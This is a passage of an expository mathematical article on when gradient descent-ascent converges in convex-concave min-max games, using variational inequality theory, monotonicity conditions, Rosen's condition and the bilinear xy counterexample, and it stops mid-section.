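# Convergence of gradient methods in convex-concave games: what variational inequality theory guarantees, and where it stops for neural networks

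## From a two-player game to a variational inequality

In a two-player zero-sum game on continuous variables, one player picks a vector $x$ to minimize a function $f(x, y)$, and the other picks a vector $y$ to maximize it. The game is convex-concave when $f$ is convex in $x$ for every fixed $y$ and concave in $y$ for every fixed $x$. Each player then faces an ordinary convex optimization problem when the other's choice is fixed. Rock-paper-scissors with mixed strategies has this form, as does a convex program when a second player chooses the Lagrange multipliers for its constraints.

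Gradient methods are the least computationally demanding way to look for a solution. Each player repeatedly takes a small step along the slope of $f$ in the direction that player prefers. This works well for minimizing one convex function, but it may not work well for games. Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2024) give this contrast in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* as their reason for moving beyond plain gradient descent when a problem involves equilibria instead of minima.

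Variational inequality theory shows which methods work. In lecture notes, Nagurney dates the theory to Hartman and Stampacchia's 1966 work on partial differential equations, and the breakthrough in finite dimensions to Dafermos's 1980 work on traffic. Rockafellar had already set out the link to games in a 1968 lecture, *Convex Functions, Monotone Operators and Variational Inequalities*. The standard reference is Facchinei and Pang's *Finite-Dimensional Variational Inequalities and Complementarity Problems* (2003), which covers the basic theory in its first volume and iterative algorithms in its second.

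### The game and its vector field

Let $X$ and $Y$ be non-empty closed convex sets in Euclidean space (closed: they contain their boundary; convex: they contain the segment between any two of their points), and let $f$ be continuously differentiable. The min-max problem is

$$\min_{x \in X} \max_{y \in Y} f(x, y).$$

A saddle point is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

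$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*) \quad \text{for all } x \in X,\ y \in Y.$$

A saddle point is exactly a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game. A player does at least as well by choosing second as by choosing first, so the max-min value never exceeds the min-max value. When a saddle point exists, the two values are equal and the order of play does not matter.

Now stack the two players into one vector $z = (x, y)$, which lives in the product set $Z = X \times Y$, and define

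$$F(z) = \big(\nabla_x f(x, y),\ -\nabla_y f(x, y)\big).$$

The minus sign in $F$ lets both players move along $-F$, even though the first wants to go down the slope and the second wants to go up. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent is then $z_{k+1} = P_Z(z_k - \eta F(z_k))$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection $P_Z$ maps a point to the nearest point of $Z$.

In general, $F$ is not the gradient of any function, so this is not projected gradient descent on some function of $z$, although it has the same form. A smooth vector field on the whole space is a gradient only if its matrix of first derivatives is symmetric. For $f(x, y) = xy$, the field is $F = (y, -x)$, and its derivative matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ is antisymmetric. This field is therefore not a gradient, and its arrows circle the origin.

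What survives is a weaker property, monotonicity: $\langle F(z) - F(w), z - w\rangle \ge 0$ for every $z$ and $w$ in $Z$. Rockafellar gets it for differentiable convex-concave functions by adding four inequalities. Take two points $z = (x, y)$ and $w = (u, v)$. A convex function lies above its tangents, which gives two inequalities for the first player:

$$f(u, y) \ge f(x, y) + \langle \nabla_x f(x, y), u - x\rangle, \qquad f(x, v) \ge f(u, v) + \langle \nabla_x f(u, v), x - u\rangle.$$

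Since $-f$ is convex in $y$, there are two more for the second:

$$-f(x, v) \ge -f(x, y) - \langle \nabla_y f(x, y), v - y\rangle, \qquad -f(u, y) \ge -f(u, v) - \langle \nabla_y f(u, v), y - v\rangle.$$

Adding the four inequalities cancels every value of $f$ and leaves $0 \ge \langle F(z) - F(w), w - z\rangle$, which is monotonicity. For $f = xy$ the inner product is zero for every pair of points, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone.

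### Saddle points are the solutions

The variational inequality for $F$ and $Z$ asks for a point $z^* \in Z$ with

$$\langle F(z^*), z - z^*\rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \in Z.$$

In words, no feasible direction from $z^*$ makes an acute angle with $-F(z^*)$, the direction the players would like to move. If $z^*$ lies in the interior of $Z$, every direction is feasible and the condition reduces to $F(z^*) = 0$. On the boundary, $F(z^*)$ may be non-zero as long as the players' preferred move points out of the set. For example, minimizing $(x+1)^2/2$ over $[0, 1]$ gives the solution $x = 0$, where the slope is 1 and only the constraint $x \ge 0$ prevents further descent.

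When $f$ is convex-concave, its saddle points are exactly the solutions of the variational inequality. Huy and Yen (2011) prove this for closed convex sets in *Minimax Variational Inequalities*.

Suppose first that $(x^*, y^*)$ is a saddle point, and let $x$ be any point in $X$. Because $X$ is convex, the point $x_t = x^* + t(x - x^*)$ stays in $X$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, and $f(x_t, y^*) - f(x^*, y^*) \ge 0$. Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero gives $\langle \nabla_x f(x^*, y^*), x - x^*\rangle \ge 0$. The same argument for the second player gives $-\langle \nabla_y f(x^*, y^*), y - y^*\rangle \ge 0$, and adding the two inequalities gives the variational inequality.

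Conversely, suppose $z^*$ solves the variational inequality. At points of the form $(x, y^*)$, the inequality reduces to $\langle \nabla_x f(x^*, y^*), x - x^*\rangle \ge 0$. Convexity in $x$ then gives $f(x, y^*) \ge f(x^*, y^*)$, so the first player cannot gain by deviating. The same argument at points $(x^*, y)$, using concavity in $y$, shows that the second player cannot gain either.

The proof used the convexity-concavity of $f$ only to show that a solution of the variational inequality is a saddle point. Without that assumption, every saddle point of a differentiable game still solves the variational inequality, but a solution need not be a saddle point, and most of the difficulties with nonconvex games start there. For example, the one-player game $f(x, y) = -x^2/2$ on $[-1, 1]$ has $F = -x$ in the first coordinate, and the solutions in $x$ are $-1$, $0$ and $1$. Of all the points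 in the interval, $x = 0$ is the worst for the minimizer.

The equivalence also holds for games with more than two players and for players whose interests are not opposed. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, proves it for any number of players with differentiable payoffs, each concave in its own player's choice. Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues (2012), in *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games*, use it to study competition for power and bandwidth in wireless networks. Monotonicity is automatic in convex-concave zero-sum games, but in a general game it is an extra assumption.

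### Four grades of good behaviour

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that the simplest methods converge, so the theorems in later sections assume more. The conditions below must hold for all $z$ and $w$ in $Z$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm.

- $F$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $\|F(z) - F(w)\| \le L\|z - w\|$. The field cannot change abruptly, which is what makes a finite step safe.
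- $F$ is monotone if $\langle F(z) - F(w), z - w\rangle \ge 0$.
- $F$ is co-coercive with constant $c > 0$ if $\langle F(z) - F(w), z - w\rangle \ge c\|F(z) - F(w)\|^2$.
- $F$ is strongly monotone with constant $\mu > 0$ if $\langle F(z) - F(w), z - w\rangle \ge \mu\|z - w\|^2$.

Facchinei and Pang state on page 164 of their first volume that if $F$ is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, then it is co-coercive, and that every co-coercive $F$ is monotone. The first implication holds because Lipschitz continuity gives $\|z - w\|^2 \ge \|F(z) - F(w)\|^2 / L^2$, so strong monotonicity yields co-coercivity with $c = \mu / L^2$. The second holds because a squared length is never negative. Co-coercivity also implies Lipschitz continuity with constant $1/c$, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

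Neither implication reverses. If $f(x, y) = x^2/2$, which does not depend on $y$, then $F = (x, 0)$ is co-coercive with $c = 1$ but not strongly monotone, because two points that differ only in $y$ have the same $F$. If $f(x, y) = xy$, then $F$ is monotone and Lipschitz with $L = 1$ but not co-coercive for any $c > 0$, because the left side of the co-coercivity inequality is always zero while the right side is positive for any two distinct points.

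One family of games runs through all the cases. Take

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{a}{2}x^2 + bxy - \tfrac{a}{2}y^2, \qquad F(z) = (ax + by,\ -bx + ay),$$

with $x$ and $y$ real numbers and $a \ge 0$. The coupling terms cancel in the inner product, leaving $\langle F(z) - F(w), z - w\rangle = a\|z - w\|^2$, while $\|F(z) - F(w)\|^2 = (a^2 + b^2)\|z - w\|^2$. So $\mu = a$, $L = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, and the best co-coercivity constant is $c = a/(a^2 + b^2)$, which is exactly $\mu/L^2$: the chain gives away nothing here. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ the numbers are $\mu = 1$, $L \approx 3.16$ and $c = 0.1$. Raising the coupling $b$ leaves $\mu$ alone and ruins $c$. Huy and Yen do the matrix version, where the coupling matrix drops out in the same way and the game on the whole space is strongly monotone exactly when both players' own curvature matrices are positive definite.

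If a convex function on the whole space has an $L$-Lipschitz gradient, the Baillon–Haddad theorem shows that the gradient is co-coercive with constant $c = 1/L$, so there is no need to assume co-coercivity separately. The proof requires $F$ to be a gradient. In a game it generally isn't, so co-coercivity must be proved another way or assumed.

Projection needs one fact of its own. The nearest point $p = P_Z(u)$ is the only point of $Z$ that satisfies $\langle p - u, z - p\rangle \ge 0$ for all $z \in Z$. Write that condition for two points $u$ and $v$, test each against the other's projection and add: the result is

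$$\|P_Z(u) - P_Z(v)\|^2 \le \langle u - v, P_Z(u) - P_Z(v)\rangle,$$

and therefore $\|P_Z(u) - P_Z(v)\| \le \|u - v\|$. Projecting never pushes two points apart, so constraints do no harm in convergence proofs. On a box, projection just clips each coordinate to its range.

### When a solution exists, and when there is only one

By the characterization of projection, with $u = z^* - \eta F(z^*)$ and $p = z^*$, a point solves the variational inequality if and only if

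$$z^* = P_Z(z^* - \eta F(z^*)),$$

for any step size $\eta > 0$. Solutions are the points that a projected gradient step leaves where they are.

A solution exists whenever $F$ is continuous and $Z$ is non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded). Under these conditions, $z \mapsto P_Z(z - F(z))$ is a continuous map of $Z$ into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and that fixed point is a solution. This is Corollary 2.2.5 in Facchinei and Pang; Huy and Yen credit the result to Hartman and Stampacchia. The result does not require monotonicity, so even a nonconvex game on a box has a solution of its variational inequality, though it may have no saddle point.

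Without boundedness, a solution may not exist. For example, the function $f(x, y) = e^x$, with both variables ranging over the real line, is convex in $x$ and, being constant in $y$, concave in $y$. Its field $F = (e^x, 0)$ is continuous and monotone, but a solution would need $e^x = 0$, which is impossible. The max-min and min-max values are both zero, but no choice of $x$ attains them. Under gradient descent from $x = 0$ with step size 1, $x$ keeps decreasing, ever more slowly, and reaches about $-13.8$ after a million steps. If $x$ is restricted to $[-5, 5]$, the game has a solution at the boundary, $x = -5$.

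If $F$ is continuous and strongly monotone on a non-empty closed convex set $Z$, the variational inequality has exactly one solution, even when $Z$ is unbounded (Facchinei and Pang, Theorem 2.3.3). Sakos attributes the following proof of uniqueness to Rosen. If $z^*$ and $w^*$ are both solutions, then $\langle F(z^*), w^* - z^*\rangle \ge 0$ and $\langle F(w^*), z^* - w^*\rangle \ge 0$. Adding these inequalities gives $\langle F(z^*) - F(w^*), z^* - w^*\rangle \le 0$. By strong monotonicity, the left side is at least $\mu\|z^* - w^*\|^2$, so $z^* = w^*$.

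A solution exists on an unbounded set because strong monotonicity makes $F$ coercive, meaning that the component of $F$ pointing away from any reference point grows without bound with distance from that point. The field of $e^x$ is not coercive, since it tends to zero as $x \to -\infty$.

### Minty's form

There is a second way to write the problem, due to George Minty, that moves $F$ from the unknown solution to the test point:

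$$\langle F(z), z - z^*\rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \in Z.$$

When $F$ is continuous and monotone and $Z$ is convex, the two forms have the same solutions. Sakos (2025) proves each direction separately in *Learning with Variational Inequalities*, because each uses only one of the two assumptions on $F$.

If $F$ is monotone, a solution $z^*$ of the usual form also solves Minty's. Monotonicity gives $\langle F(z) - F(z^*), z - z^*\rangle \ge 0$, so $\langle F(z), z - z^*\rangle \ge \langle F(z^*), z - z^*\rangle \ge 0$, where the last inequality is the usual form.

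The converse, that a solution of Minty's form also solves the usual form, uses the continuity of $F$. Suppose $z^*$ satisfies Minty's form. For any $z \in Z$ and $t \in (0, 1]$, let $z_t = z^* + t(z - z^*)$, the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $z^*$ to $z$. Minty's form at $z_t$ is $\langle F(z_t), t(z - z^*)\rangle \ge 0$, and dividing by $t$ gives $\langle F(z_t), z - z^*\rangle \ge 0$. As $t \to 0$, $F(z_t)$ tends to $F(z^*)$ by continuity, which gives the usual form, $\langle F(z^*), z - z^*\rangle \ge 0$.

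Algorithms care about the difference because they can evaluate $F$ at the point they have reached and never at the solution. One gradient step without projection changes the squared distance to $z^*$ as follows:

$$\|z - \eta F(z) - z^*\|^2 = \|z - z^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle F(z), z - z^*\rangle + \eta^2\|F(z)\|^2.$$

Minty's form means that the middle term never increases the distance to the solution. The last term always increases it, unless $F(z) = 0$. Whether a method converges depends on whether the middle term can offset the last one, and for $f = xy$ the middle term is zero everywhere.

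Minty's form also implies that the saddle points of a convex-concave game form a closed convex set, because each test point $z$ confines $z^*$ to a closed half-space and any intersection of closed half-spaces is closed and convex. Without monotonicity, the solution set need not be convex. The example $-x^2/2$ has three isolated solutions, and Minty's form fails at $x^* = 0$ because $F(x)(x - 0) = -x^2$ is negative for every $x \neq 0$. Some nonconvex games still have a point that satisfies Minty's form, and a later section assumes that such a point exists.

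### Measuring progress

A convergence rate is a statement about some quantity going to zero, and theorems in this field differ in which quantity they track.

The most natural measure of convergence is the distance $\|z - z^*\|$, or the distance to the nearest solution if there are several. It is the one measure we cannot compute while the method is running, because $z^*$ is unknown.

The natural residual, $\|z - P_Z(z - F(z))\|$, costs one evaluation of $F$ and one projection. It is zero exactly at solutions, by the fixed-point property above. How much a small residual means depends on $F$. If $F$ is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, then

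$$\|z - z^*\| \le \frac{1 + L}{\mu}\,\|z - P_Z(z - F(z))\|,$$

so a small residual certifies a nearby solution. To see why, write $r = z - P_Z(z - F(z))$, add the projection inequality tested at $z^*$ to the variational inequality tested at $z - r$, and apply the two constants. Without strong monotonicity there is no such certificate. In the game $e^x$ the residual at $x = -10$ is about $0.000045$, and there is no solution to be near.

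Then there is the duality gap, which measures how much the two players together could gain by best responses to the current point:

$$\text{gap}(x, y) = \max_{y' \in Y} f(x, y') - \min_{x' \in X} f(x', y).$$

The duality gap is never negative and is zero exactly at saddle points. Sakos uses two related measures defined using only $F$: the largest value over $z'$ of $\langle F(z), z - z'\rangle$, based on the usual form of the variational inequality, and the largest value over $z'$ of $\langle F(z'), z - z'\rangle$, based on Minty's form. The duality gap is the easiest of the three to interpret because it has the same units as the payoff. The tangent inequalities that gave monotonicity also show that the duality gap is at least Minty's version and at most the usual one. A bound on the usual version therefore also bounds the duality gap. Many proofs instead bound Minty's version, which gives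 a formally weaker guarantee.

All of these gaps can be infinite on unbounded sets. For $f = xy$ on the whole plane, the gap is infinite everywhere except at the origin, because each player can improve their payoff without limit whenever the other's variable is non-zero. Authors avoid this by restricting the best responses to a bounded region. On the square $[-1, 1]^2$ the gap is $|x| + |y|$, so at the corner $(1, 1)$ it is 2, while the distance to the solution is about 1.41 and the residual is 1.

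Theorems also differ in which point their guarantees apply to. The last iterate is the method's most recent point. The best iterate is the visited point with the smallest residual so far, and a guarantee about it allows the method to come close to a solution and then move away. The averaged iterate is the mean of all the points visited.

The last and best iterates can fail to improve even when the average reaches the saddle point. For example, a method for the game $xy$ on the square might cycle through the points $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. Each point has gap 1, but their mean is the origin, which is the saddle point.

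Averaging works here for a reason that is specific to convex-concave games. Write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the means over $K$ steps. Convexity in $x$ and concavity in $y$ give, for every pair of responses $x'$ and $y'$,

$$f(\bar{x}, y') - f(x', \bar{y}) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x_k, y') - f(x', y_k)\big].$$

If no fixed response would have gained much on average over the run, the averaged point has a small gap, even if every individual point was bad. If $f$ is not convex-concave, the inequality behind this guarantee need not hold, and we have no reason to expect the average of many poor points to be good.

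## A game with curvature for both players: plain gradient steps converge

A simple game that gradient steps do solve gives each player some curvature of their own and couples the two through a product:

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2 + xy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2, \qquad F(z) = (\mu x + y,\ -x + \mu y).$$

This game belongs to the family from the previous section, with $a = \mu$ and $b = 1$, so $F$ is strongly monotone with constant $\mu$ and its Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies $L^2 = 1 + \mu^2$. The origin is the only saddle point on the whole plane. When $\mu$ is small, the players' step direction $-F$ points mostly around the origin and only slightly towards it.

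### Every step shrinks the distance

Take any field $F$ that is strongly monotone and $L$-Lipschitz on a closed convex set $Z$, and let $z^*$ be its solution. A projected gradient step leaves $z^*$ where it is, and projection never pushes two points apart. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}\|z_{k+1} - z^*\|^2 &\le \|(z_k - \eta F(z_k)) - (z^* - \eta F(z^*))\|^2 \\ &= \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle F(z_k) - F(z^*), z_k - z^*\rangle + \eta^2\|F(z_k) - F(z^*)\|^2 \\ &\le (1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2)\,\|z_k - z^*\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

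The last line bounds the inner product using strong monotonicity and the squared length using the Lipschitz condition. The factor is below 1 exactly when $0 < \eta < 2\mu/L^2$, and it is smallest at $\eta = \mu/L^2$, where it equals $1 - \mu^2/L^2 = 1 - 1/\kappa^2$.

Sakos credits the theorem to Zarantonello (1960) and includes the endpoints of the step interval, but they must be excluded because the factor is 1 at $\eta = 2\mu/L^2$. In the game above, players using that step size stay on a circle around the saddle point forever.

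Without constraints, the inequalities all hold with equality in this game, so each step multiplies the squared distance by exactly $1 - 2\eta\mu + \eta^2L^2$, wherever the players start. For $\mu = 0.1$, $L^2 = 1.01$ and the best step size is $0.1/1.01 \approx 0.099$. The table gives the number of steps needed to cut the squared distance by a factor of a million (the distance by a factor of a thousand).

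| Step size | Factor per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9981 | about 7,270 |
| 0.05 | 0.9925 | about 1,840 |
| 0.099 | 0.9901 | about 1,390 |
| 0.15 | 0.9927 | about 1,890 |
| 0.19 | 0.9985 | about 8,970 |
| 0.2 | 1.0004 | never |

### Why the count grows like $\kappa^2$

The angle between $-F(z)$ and the direction from $z$ to the saddle point has cosine $\mu/L$. For $\mu = 0.1$ the angle is about 84 degrees, so each step is almost perpendicular to the direction of the saddle point. The step size $\mu/L^2$ is the best one because it takes the players to the point along $-F(z)$ that is closest to the saddle point. The remaining distance is the old distance times the sine of the angle, so each step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \mu^2/L^2$. Reaching a fixed accuracy therefore takes on the order of $\kappa^2$ steps. With the best step size, the millionfold reduction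 in squared distance takes 20 steps for $\mu = 1$, about 1,390 for $\mu = 0.1$ and about 138,000 for $\mu = 0.01$.

Minimization with the same constants takes far fewer steps. Wadia and colleagues give a per-step factor of roughly $1 - \mu/L$ for gradient descent on a strongly convex function. At that rate, the $\mu = 0.1$ constants would need about 130 steps.

Could unequal step sizes for the two players help? Not in general. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) gives a game with three variables per player in which simultaneous descent-ascent needs at least on the order of

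$$(\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}^2)\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}$$

steps to bring the squared distance below $\epsilon$, for every pair of constant step sizes. Here $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$ are each player's own ratio of largest to smallest curvature, and $\kappa_{xy}$ is the strength of the coupling divided by the geometric mean of the two smallest curvatures. The matching upper bound agrees up to logarithms. In our game $\kappa_x = \kappa_y = 1$ and $\kappa_{xy} = 1/\mu = 10$, while $\kappa^2 = 101$.

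So the quadratic dependence comes from the interaction between the players. Poor conditioning in a player's own problem increases the number of steps only linearly, so $\kappa^2$ computed from $F$ as a whole can overestimate how many are needed. The lower bound applies only to plain gradient steps, though. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the extragradient method solves the same game far faster.

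### The wider theorem: co-coercive fields

Gradient steps can converge without strong monotonicity. Theorem 12.1.8 in Facchinei and Pang's second volume assumes only that $F$ is co-coercive with constant $c$ on a closed convex set and that the variational inequality has a solution. The last iterate of projected gradient steps with a constant step size $\eta$ between 0 and $2c$ then converges to a solution from any starting point, without averaging.

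The proof starts from the same expansion. Write $D_k = F(z_k) - F(z^*)$ for any solution $z^*$. Co-coercivity turns the inner product into a squared length:

$$\|(z_k - \eta F(z_k)) - (z^* - \eta F(z^*))\|^2 \le \|z_k - z^*\|^2 - \eta(2c - \eta)\|D_k\|^2.$$

The distance to every solution therefore never increases. The total of the decreases is finite, so $D_k \to 0$.

It remains to show that the step lengths go to zero. The projection inequality from the previous section has an equivalent form, $\|P_Z(u) - P_Z(v)\|^2 \le \|u - v\|^2 - \|(u - P_Z(u)) - (v - P_Z(v))\|^2$. With $u = z_k - \eta F(z_k)$ and $v = z^* - \eta F(z^*)$, the subtracted term is $\|z_k - z_{k+1} - \eta D_k\|^2$, which must go to zero. Since $D_k \to 0$ as well, $z_k - z_{k+1} \to 0$. The iterates stay in a bounded region, so some subsequence converges, and by continuity its limit is a fixed point of the projected step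 and therefore a solution. Since the distance to that solution never increases and comes arbitrarily close to zero, the whole sequence converges to it.

For a game that the theorem covers and the contraction proof does not, let each player control two numbers of which only the sum matters:

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{\mu}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^2 + (x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2) - \tfrac{\mu}{2}(y_1 + y_2)^2.$$

The construction comes from a remark in *A Projection-Based Algorithm for Solving Stochastic Inverse Variational Inequality Problems* (2023). If $F$ is co-coercive with constant $c$, then for any matrix $A$ and vector $d$, $A^\top F(Az) + d$ is co-coercive with constant $c/\|A\|^2$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector. Here $A$ adds up each pair, so $\|A\|^2 = 2$, and for $\mu = 0.1$ the constant is about 0.0495.

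Raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by the same amount leaves $F$ unchanged, so $F$ is not strongly monotone, and the solutions form a plane. Gradient steps still converge for any step size below 0.099. Each step changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. From $x = (3, 1)$, $y = (0, 0)$, the method converges to $x = (1, -1)$, $y = (0, 0)$.

The theorem does not give a convergence rate. *End-to-End Learning and Intervention in Games* (2020) uses the same condition, $\eta < 2c$, to guarantee that a projection method finds the equilibrium, and it describes the convergence as typically linear (the distance shrinks by a constant factor per step). But convergence can be much slower. A lone player minimizing $x^4/4$ on $[-1, 1]$ has a co-coercive gradient with $c = 1/3$, but starting from $x = 1$ with step $1/3$, the player is still about 0.039 from the minimum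 after a thousand steps.

Plain gradient steps can converge even when the field is neither strongly monotone nor co-coercive. An example is the game $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2 + xy$ on the whole plane, where the second player has no curvature. When $x = 0$, a step moves at right angles to the direction of the solution and so increases the distance to it, but over many steps the method still converges. For strongly coupled games, the bound that Azizian and colleagues derive near a solution depends on the sum of the two players' curvatures, so curvature for one player can be enough. In this game their factor for the squared distance is $1 - \mu^2/4$, or 0.9975 for $\mu = 0.1$. At that rate the method takes about 5,520 steps, roughly four times as many as when both players have curvature.

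### Why minimization is safe and the interaction term is not

The proof of the Baillon–Haddad theorem shows what a game lacks. Let $g$ be convex with an $L$-Lipschitz gradient. Fix a point $w$ and subtract from $g$ its slope at $w$, giving $\varphi(u) = g(u) - \langle\nabla g(w), u\rangle$. This function is convex and has its minimum at $w$. A gradient step of size $1/L$ from any other point $z$ lowers $\varphi$ by at least $\|\nabla\varphi(z)\|^2/2L$ and cannot take it below the minimum, so

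$$\varphi(w) \le \varphi(z) - \tfrac{1}{2L}\|\nabla g(z) - \nabla g(w)\|^2.$$

Adding this inequality to the same one with $z$ and $w$ exchanged cancels the values of $g$ and leaves co-coercivity with constant $1/L$. The argument needs a single function that a gradient descent step decreases. In a game, $f$ does not fill this role, because a step along $-F$ lowers $f$ through $x$ and raises it through $y$.

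Minimization also allows a cross term, but convexity limits its size. The function $\tfrac{a}{2}x^2 + bxy + \tfrac{a}{2}y^2$ is convex only if $|b| \le a$, so the curvature $a$ is always at least as large as the coupling. A convex-concave game has no such limit, because its definition only constrains the objective in each player's variable with the other's held fixed. The coupling $b$ can be a thousand times $a$, or $a$ can be zero. The term $bxy$ increases the length of the field but not its component toward the equilibrium.

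This also accounts for the gap between $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2$. If $F$ is both strongly monotone and co-coercive, the step $\eta = c$ multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most $1 - \mu c$. Gradients have $c = 1/L$, which gives $1 - 1/\kappa$. For games the general guarantee is only $c = \mu/L^2$, which gives $1 - 1/\kappa^2$. Wadia and colleagues remark in passing that every strongly monotone, $L$-Lipschitz field is co-coercive with constant $1/L$. The game in this section is a counterexample, since at $\mu = 0.1$ its constant is 0.099 while $1/L$ is 0.995. Co-coercivity is also a common assumption in work on games with noisy gradients, which a later section covers.

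### Rosen's condition for many players

A condition of this kind for games with any number of players goes back to Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). Suppose player $i$ picks $x_i$ from a bounded closed convex set and has a payoff $u_i$ that is concave in $x_i$. Rosen proved that an equilibrium always exists, but it need not be unique. For example, if two players on $[-1, 1]$ have costs $\tfrac12 x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12 x_2^2 + 3x_1x_2$, the game is concave and has three equilibria, at $(0,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) traces both concave and monotone games to Rosen and notes that every monotone game is concave, but not every concave game is monotone.

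For uniqueness Rosen asked for diagonal strict concavity. Choose positive weights $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and stack the weighted gradients into $F_r(x) = (-r_1\nabla_1 u_1(x), \dots, -r_n\nabla_n u_n(x))$, where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient in player $i$'s own choice. The condition is that for some such weights

$$\langle F_r(x) - F_r(x'), x - x'\rangle > 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \ne x'.$$

This is strict monotonicity of $F_r$, which is weaker than strong monotonicity because the inner product may be tiny compared with the squared distance. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) points out that strictly convex-concave zero-sum games satisfy it. Equal weights are enough for these games because they cancel the interaction between the players.

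Rosen then let the players move continuously, each following their own weighted gradient, $dx_i/dt = r_i\nabla_i u_i(x)$, with the motion cut off at the edge of the feasible set. Under diagonal strict concavity every starting point leads to the unique equilibrium $x^*$. When each player has a separate set, the proof takes one line:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|x - x^*\|^2 \le -\langle F_r(x), x - x^*\rangle \le -\langle F_r(x) - F_r(x^*), x - x^*\rangle < 0.$$

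The second inequality is the variational inequality at $x^*$, which survives the weights because it holds for each player separately.

The weights can be used to measure distance instead of setting each player's speed. If every player follows the plain gradient, the weighted distance $\sum_i r_i\|x_i - x_i^*\|^2$ decreases by the same calculation, so the players don't need to know the weights. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) builds on this idea. It interprets Rosen's condition as the existence of a positive diagonal rescaling that makes the symmetric part of the derivative matrix of $F$ positive definite, and replaces that condition with a test that uses only coarse bounds on each player's curvature and on the couplings between players.

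Rosen also allowed constraints that involve both players' choices, and under these the equilibrium may not be unique. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, gives a two-player example on $[0,1]^2$ with $F = (x_1 - x_2,\ x_1 + 2x_2)$, which is strongly monotone and has its only equilibrium at $(0,0)$. With the joint constraint $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, every point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ with $x_1 \ge 1/2$ becomes an equilibrium, although the variational inequality still has the single solution $(1, 0)$. Different weights select different points on the line, depending on how they divide the burden of meeting the constraint between the players. This does not arise in the min-max problems here, because each player has a separate constraint set.

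In the game that opened this section, the coupling slows convergence only because the players take finite steps. Rosen's flow with equal weights shrinks the squared distance at the rate $2\mu$ however strong the coupling is. For $\mu = 0.1$, the millionfold reduction takes 69 units of time. The best gradient steps need about 138 units, because the outward drift $\eta^2L^2$ cancels exactly half of the inward pull $2\eta\mu$.

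Under strict monotonicity alone, gradient steps of constant size can fail to converge. The game $x^4/4 + xy - y^4/4$ on a box around the origin satisfies Rosen's condition, so the gradient flow converges to the saddle point. But close to the origin, the curvature vanishes faster than the coupling, so gradient steps of any constant size move the players away from it. They end up circling it at a distance of about 0.26 with $\eta = 0.1$ and about 0.08 with $\eta = 0.01$.

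## The game xy: plain gradient steps fail and the extragradient method converges

If we set the curvature to zero in the previous section's game, we get $f(x, y) = xy$, with $F(z) = (y, -x)$ and $L = 1$. The first section showed that this field is not co-coercive, so neither convergence theorem for plain gradient steps applies. The origin is still the only saddle point.

### Gradient steps spiral outward

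Descent-ascent sends $(x, y)$ to $(x - \eta y,\ y + \eta x)$. The cross terms cancel when we square and add:

$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Each step is perpendicular to the line from the current point to the saddle point, so the old distance and the step length are the legs of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the new distance. With $\eta = 0.5$, every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.25, so ten steps from distance 1 end at a squared distance of 9.31.

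Facchinei and Pang give this counterexample as Example 12.1.3, and Paccagnan cites it to show that the projection method can fail without strong monotonicity. Korpelevich had already remarked in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems* (1976) that, apart from degenerate cases, the gradient method does not converge on bilinear functions for any step length.

Shrinking the steps doesn't bring the players to the saddle point. With steps $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ the squared distance from it tends to $\prod_k (1 + 1/k^2) = \sinh(\pi)/\pi \approx 3.68$ times its starting value, while the total angle turned is infinite, so the players keep circling at a distance that approaches a constant. If the steps shrink faster, like $1/k^2$, the players converge, but to a point farther from the saddle point than where they started.

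Averaging does not help on the unbounded plane either. Adding up the steps shows that the mean of the first $K$ points lies at distance $\|z_K - z_0\|/(\eta K)$ from the origin. The numerator grows geometrically, so the mean diverges too. With $\eta = 0.5$, the mean of the first hundred points is about 1,400 from the origin.

### Constraints stop the growth but not the circling

Suppose each player must stay in $[-1, 1]$. A step that stays inside the square increases the distance to the origin, as before. A step that leaves the square is clipped, so at least one coordinate equals $\pm 1$ and the distance is at least 1. The players therefore never get closer to the saddle point than the smaller of 1 and their starting distance.

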